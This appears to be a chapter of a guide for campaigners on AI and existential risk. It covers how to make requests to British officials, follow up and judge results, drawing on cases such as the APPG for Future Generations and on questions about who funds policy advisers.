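Suppose an official asks whether today's AI agents could cause a blackout in Britain. The campaigner might say: "I don't know. I've seen tests where agents broke into companies' systems, but none on a British electricity network. The AI Security Institute or the network operator may know more. I'll ask both and write to you by Friday, whether or not they tell me."

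Officials may also ask questions that nobody can answer, such as what year AI might escape human control. Promising to look that up would be misleading. It is better to say that experts don't know either, and to return to precautions that make sense whatever the date.

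## Making a request, following up and judging the result

The one-page brief ends by asking a DSIT official for 30 minutes in January. The official can agree to this without asking anyone, though it is a very small request when the danger is human extinction. If a request is beyond an official's powers, they can only refuse it, pass it upwards or leave it unanswered.

### A ladder of requests

Asking civil servants to endorse a campaign may make them wary of another meeting, but they can help in many smaller ways. The requests below are ordered roughly from small to large and are based on British arrangements.

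| Request | Who can usually agree | What it costs them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say which team handles the subject | Any official | A few minutes |
| Introduce a colleague in another department | Any official | Some credibility, if the meeting goes badly |
| Comment on a scenario | An official who works on the risk | Half an hour and some reading |
| Add the scenario to an exercise already in the calendar | The team running the exercise | A few days of work |
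| Commission an assessment from outside experts | A senior official with a budget | Money and several months |
| Ask about the risk in a public consultation | Senior officials, usually with a minister's approval | A duty to read and answer the replies |
| Name a department to own the risk | Ministers or the Cabinet Office | An argument between departments |
| Pay for a programme | A minister and the Treasury | Money that another programme wanted |
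| Create a legal power | Ministers and Parliament | Time in Parliament and probably a public dispute |

A good request is the largest one that the official can grant alone or with one colleague's agreement. It also helps to ask about the next step, for example, "If your team thinks this scenario is realistic, who decides what goes into the next exercise?" If the official refuses, the campaigner can ask what would have to change, since "we have no staff until April" calls for a different response from "ministers have ruled this out".

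### Two proposals that came too early

Around 2014, a group at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, tried starting much higher up the ladder. The group, which included Toby Ord, thought of hundreds of policies and had more than a dozen meetings with British politicians, party advisers and civil servants. Meetings were easier to get than expected, but the policymakers set most of the ideas aside without investigating them. Some ideas would have cost the government money. Building more disaster shelters was too weird, increasing immigration was too unpopular, and interest groups could have blocked larger crates for pigs.

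The group looked more closely at two proposals on new technologies and judged both premature. The first was an international panel on the risks of biotechnology, modelled on the UN's climate panel, which reports what climate scientists agree on. Biologists still disagreed even about whether certain dangerous experiments should happen at all. Steve Stedman, a former UN Assistant Secretary-General, had funding to set up such a panel. He spoke to more than fifty experts, found no senior scientist willing to champion it, and returned the remaining money. The scientists would have had to volunteer their time for a project that might well restrict their own research.

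The second proposal was for a parliamentary committee to hold an inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. The government has to reply in writing to a committee's report, so an inquiry looked like an easy way to get an official position. But committees mostly compile what witnesses tell them, and hardly anyone had studied what governments could do about existential risk. The inquiry would also have needed several sympathetic members, including one willing to spend a lot of time on it.

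A similar request succeeded about six years later, when the House of Lords set up its committee on risk assessment and risk planning. By the time the committee reported, Covid-19 had made the subject urgent, and witnesses could offer detailed proposals, including Ord's three lines of defence. The committee's subject was also broader and more familiar than existential risk from technology. The earlier work had some effect too. Senior civil servants in several departments read the group's report, and the government's chief scientist invited the group to write a chapter on existential risk for an annual report.

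Campaigners can avoid the same trouble by checking whether experts agree on the problem and whether anyone has worked out a response. Because experts disagree so much about loss of control over AI, an international treaty is a harder first request than an exercise.

### The promise to review risk assessment

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon asked for better risk assessment, which officials could act on much sooner. They ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, a group of MPs and peers with no formal powers. They made the request in *Risk management in the UK* (November 2020), which drew partly on interviews with current and former civil servants. A Conservative MP and a Labour MP wrote forewords. More than 32 parliamentarians came to the online launch in February 2021, as did senior officials from the Cabinet Office.

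A month later the UK government published *Global Britain in a competitive age*, its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. It included a promise to "review our approach to risk assessment", covering how risks depend on one another and set each other off. On the morning of publication, Hilton received a letter from David Quarrey, the National Security Adviser, thanking him for his expertise. Hilton had been asking for this change for months and had found little evidence of anyone else doing so, but he admitted that it was hard to know how much difference he had made.

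About six months later, the secretariat tried to quantify its impact. In their *APPG for Future Generations impact report 2020-2021*, Natasha Brian and Hilton used two measures that are easy to confuse. "Attribution" is an organisation's share of all the useful work outsiders did to bring about a change, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100%. The "counterfactual" is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation. These figures can add up to far more than 100%, because if ten organisations each take a step that the change depends on, each can claim 100%.

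Brian and Hilton gave the APPG 85% of the credit for the government's promise and estimated a one in three chance that the government would have made it anyway (a counterfactual of 67%). Before writing the paper, they would have put that chance below 10%. They raised it because they had succeeded so easily that they might have been recommending what officials already planned.

Good evidence supports that suspicion. The same passage of the Integrated Review describes a review of the method as "currently underway". The Cabinet Office had commissioned it from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021, before the APPG's launch event. The academy had already worked on national resilience, and its review covered "concurrent, compound, and interdependent risks", so the wording that looked like Hilton's could equally have come from that review. The government used many of the academy's recommendations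 in its next assessment.

Hilton and Baylon may still have influenced the decision, because they published their paper two months before the commission and officials may have read it. The thank-you letter is evidence that officials valued the advice, but not that it changed their decision. A counterfactual of 67% looks too high. Only the officials who commissioned the academy could say what prompted them, and they might disagree with each other.

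Hilton reassessed the case in December 2025 in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, published under the username weeatquince (2025). He found real improvements in how the government identifies risks, much less change in who is accountable for them, and no change in the spending rules. He cut the impact rating from "high" to "medium" and the attribution to 50%, because groups such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had also worked to get the recommendations adopted. He left the counterfactual at 67%.

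Hilton more sharply downgraded a second success, the Scottish plans to appoint a commissioner for future generations. In 2021 the APPG had claimed 95% of the credit for those plans. By the end of 2025 Scotland still had no commissioner, and Hilton lowered the APPG's share to 45% and the impact to "low". In 2021 Brian and Hilton had calculated that the APPG achieved one major policy success for roughly every £35,000 it spent. They counted promises as successes, so the true cost per success now looks much higher.

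Hilton still thinks the small team achieved a lot, but would now lean towards more specific requests. A government can easily promise to "review its approach" because almost any review will satisfy that request. It will find it harder to agree to "assess at least three scenarios for each risk by 2028", but anyone can check whether it has done so.

### A plan that becomes "a file in a drawer"

Campaigners for food resilience want governments to prepare for a "cooling catastrophe", in which smoke from a nuclear war or ash and gas from a huge volcanic eruption block sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Nine specialists in policy on global catastrophic risks, interviewed about this work, thought that "getting a file in a drawer" could be fairly easy. The campaigners use this phrase for persuading an official to accept and store a response plan. The plan may still achieve nothing, because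 nobody can be sure that anyone will use it when harvests fail.

The specialists also saw stronger commitments. A government might add the risk to its official assessment or a law, which is probably necessary before it spends money but means little by itself. A grant or contract would be a major milestone, and at the time no government was known to have funded work on surviving a cooling catastrophe. In Argentina, which grows far more food than its people eat, civil servants and technical experts had shown interest but offered no money. The Argentine government's working manual has a chapter on food catastrophes, but it could easily go unused. Someone could check by asking which official would consult it and whether that person knows it exists.

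They also thought that campaigners overrate research, which in their experience improves what a campaign asks for but does little to make a government agree. They recommended familiar framings, such as climate change or national security, and good timing. Many believed that governments could be persuaded with fairly few resources. When asked whether ten full-time advocates could achieve a breakthrough in their country, six out of seven put the chance at 10% or more, and three of the seven put it above 50%.

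Those figures are somewhat suspect because all the specialists had an interest in effective altruism, the movement that funds much of this work, and advocates tend to think well of advocacy. Their description of the drawer is more believable because it makes their own successes look smaller.

A plan is less likely to be forgotten if it names the person responsible for maintaining it, the date of its next review and the exercise that will test it. Campaigners can ask for all three when the official accepts the plan, since they add little to what the official has already agreed to.

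### When to return and what to send

The first follow-up should arrive within a day or two, while the official remembers the conversation. It should answer anything the campaigner promised to look up, show what changed because of the official's comments, and make one request. After the meeting about AI agents, it might read:

"Thank you for your time on Tuesday. You asked whether AI agents could cause a blackout here. I've asked the network operator and will send you its answer by the 20th. You thought two weeks of power cuts was too long, so we've shortened it to five days in the attached version. Could you introduce us to whoever plans the next cyber exercise?"

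After that, another meeting makes sense when there is news, such as a test result that changes the scenario, or when the official has a decision to make. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, reports that his team had 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the congressional staff responsible for AI. That suits a lobbying group with many bills to discuss. An official whose exercise is nine months away may find quarterly meetings tiresome, and a short email will often be enough.

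Public consultations offer a more formal way to raise the subject again. The 2021 resilience strategy consultation included questions about monitoring existential risk, according to Crisis Response Journal's *National Resilience Strategy*, so campaigners could bring it up without explaining why it belonged there. In 2026 the government asked for views on the Civil Contingencies Act, which sets out local emergency planning and the government's emergency powers. Those powers bear on whether ministers could order an AI company to suspend its agents.

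That consultation closed on 5 October. *Whole-of-society resilience* (Crick, 2026) notes that the consultation asked for clear evidence to support any proposed change. A campaigner who missed the deadline can still send the team a short note before the review comes out in 2027, although a late note may get less attention. The Cabinet Office's *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* explains that the law requires a review every five years, so the one after that should fall in about 2032. A group that keeps a list of these dates can have its evidence ready when the next consultation opens.

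Parliamentary committees can put a campaigner's question to people the campaigner may never meet. *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records members of the House of Lords National Resilience Committee questioning the security minister, Angela Eagle, and Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, in the same session in July 2026. The committee published its report in November, and governments normally reply within two months, so officials are probably drafting that reply now, which makes this a good time to send them a fact they could use. An old paper can also be reused as evidence to a committee. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on the 2020 paper to answer the Lords risk committee, which was asking many of the same questions.

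British officials change jobs often, and a contact's successor may never have heard of the campaign. It helps to know at least two people in a team, at different levels, and to copy in the team's shared mailbox when sending anything important. When a contact announces a move, the campaigner can ask for an introduction to the successor and then send a half-page note of what the team agreed, with dates. It also helps to stay in touch with the old contact, who may later work in a more useful department.

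Turnover on the campaigner's side can do just as much damage. By 2024 the APPG depended on one person, and when a family emergency took her away, it had no money to hire cover. It lost its registration that March and did not hold events again until November 2025. Hilton had feared that its earlier gains would disappear, but other organisations had continued the work. A campaign with no allies can't count on that, so at least two people should know each official and have access to the notes of every meeting.

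### Signs of success, from weak to strong

The Center for AI Policy counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 media appearances in under two years. Hilton complains that policy groups often present such numbers as impact when they are only evidence of activity. Green-Lowe separates them from results, and argues that his group was past the stage where offices merely "humor" a visitor, because senior staff had started asking for its advice. The signs of impact below are ordered from weak to strong, and each can mislead.

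| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness: thanks, praise, another meeting | Refusing to meet may be more awkward than meeting | Whether the official ever contacts you first |
| Introductions | The official may be passing you on to get rid of you | Whether the colleague had read anything before you arrived |
| Changed wording | The text may never take effect. Three congressional offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits, but none of the bills passed | What anyone now has to do differently |
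| An assigned owner | The owner may have no staff or deadline. Pandemic influenza had an owner before Covid-19 | What the owner has done since |
| Money | It may pay for the easiest part of the problem, or come from an existing plan | What the money buys, and whether an earlier budget included it |
| A tested plan | The test may have been too easy, or nobody may have fixed what it found | Whether the same problems appear in the next exercise |

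A campaign can also move up this list while the danger grows, since even a tested plan may do nothing to prevent the worst outcome. The group should therefore record whether it has improved emergency response, for which it will have much better evidence, separately from whether it has made the worst outcome less likely.

To judge how much it contributed to a change, a group can write down before it starts what it expects the government to do without its involvement. It can then keep a dated record of its requests and check for decisions made before them, as the academy's commission came before the APPG's launch. Once a decision is final, an official may be willing to say what influenced it. The best person to ask is someone with no reason to be kind to the group, perhaps through an outside interviewer.

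The group should check the results again after five years, as Hilton did, because a promise can easily be counted immediately but its effect takes much longer to appear. Funders rarely wait that long, so they could ask for an estimate now and a correction later, and trust a group more if it lowers its own figures.

### Who pays for advice on existential risk

Officials and legislators have good reason to ask who is paying the person in front of them. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by the news site Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article also described critics' fear that the network would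 draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Some of those companies had ties to the network. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, for example, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government for a year or two. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in 2025 that Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. American law allows non-profits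 to pay the salaries of fellows in government, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that their funder cares about.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and lets the host office direct their work. It says that its donors and fellows hold a range of views, and that some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Congress also lacks technical staff, so the fellows give offices help they would otherwise not have.

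The reply deals fairly well with the charge that fellows take orders. The Examiner points out that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill on exports of advanced chips, but it found no evidence that the fellow shaped the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. The reply is weaker on the subtler problem of funders' influence over an office's agenda. A funder that pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology, but not in housing or pensions, affects what an office has time to work on, even if it never gives an instruction. A fellow may also want a job from the same network afterwards.

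Industry also has a great deal of access. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. Of these, 314 were with ministers at DSIT, which they say is about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all voices from outside industry. The imbalance is very large, though its exact size is unclear. lgonza and the co-author give a ratio of 8.7 industry meetings to one, but 314 divided by 28 is about 11. They may have left some meetings out of the ratio.

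The imbalance is harder to interpret. DSIT's job includes promoting the technology industry, so its ministers would meet companies often even if they ignored what the companies told them. ControlAI had no meetings with DSIT's ministers in this count, but it had chosen to concentrate on backbench MPs and peers. The writers have ties to ControlAI, but anyone can repeat the count because departments publish lists of ministers' meetings. Those lists leave out most meetings with civil servants, and the register of lobbyists leaves out companies' own staff.

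A campaigner could use these numbers to argue that officials need to hear from more people outside industry. But the numbers don't refute Stretton's objection, because a company meets a minister under its own name, whereas a fellow works inside the office and may help write the law. The companies and fellows also operate in different countries under different rules.

The simplest protection is to tell officials more than the rules require. The first email can say who employs the campaigner, who funds the work, whether any of the money comes from an AI company or its investors, and what the campaign ultimately wants. If the campaigner recommends an expert with the same funder, the official should know that too, or two allied opinions will look independent. The email might say, "A foundation that worries about AI pays my salary. It hasn't seen this proposal, and we also campaign for limits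 on the most powerful systems." Some officials will then take the proposal less seriously, but finding out from a newspaper would put them off much more.
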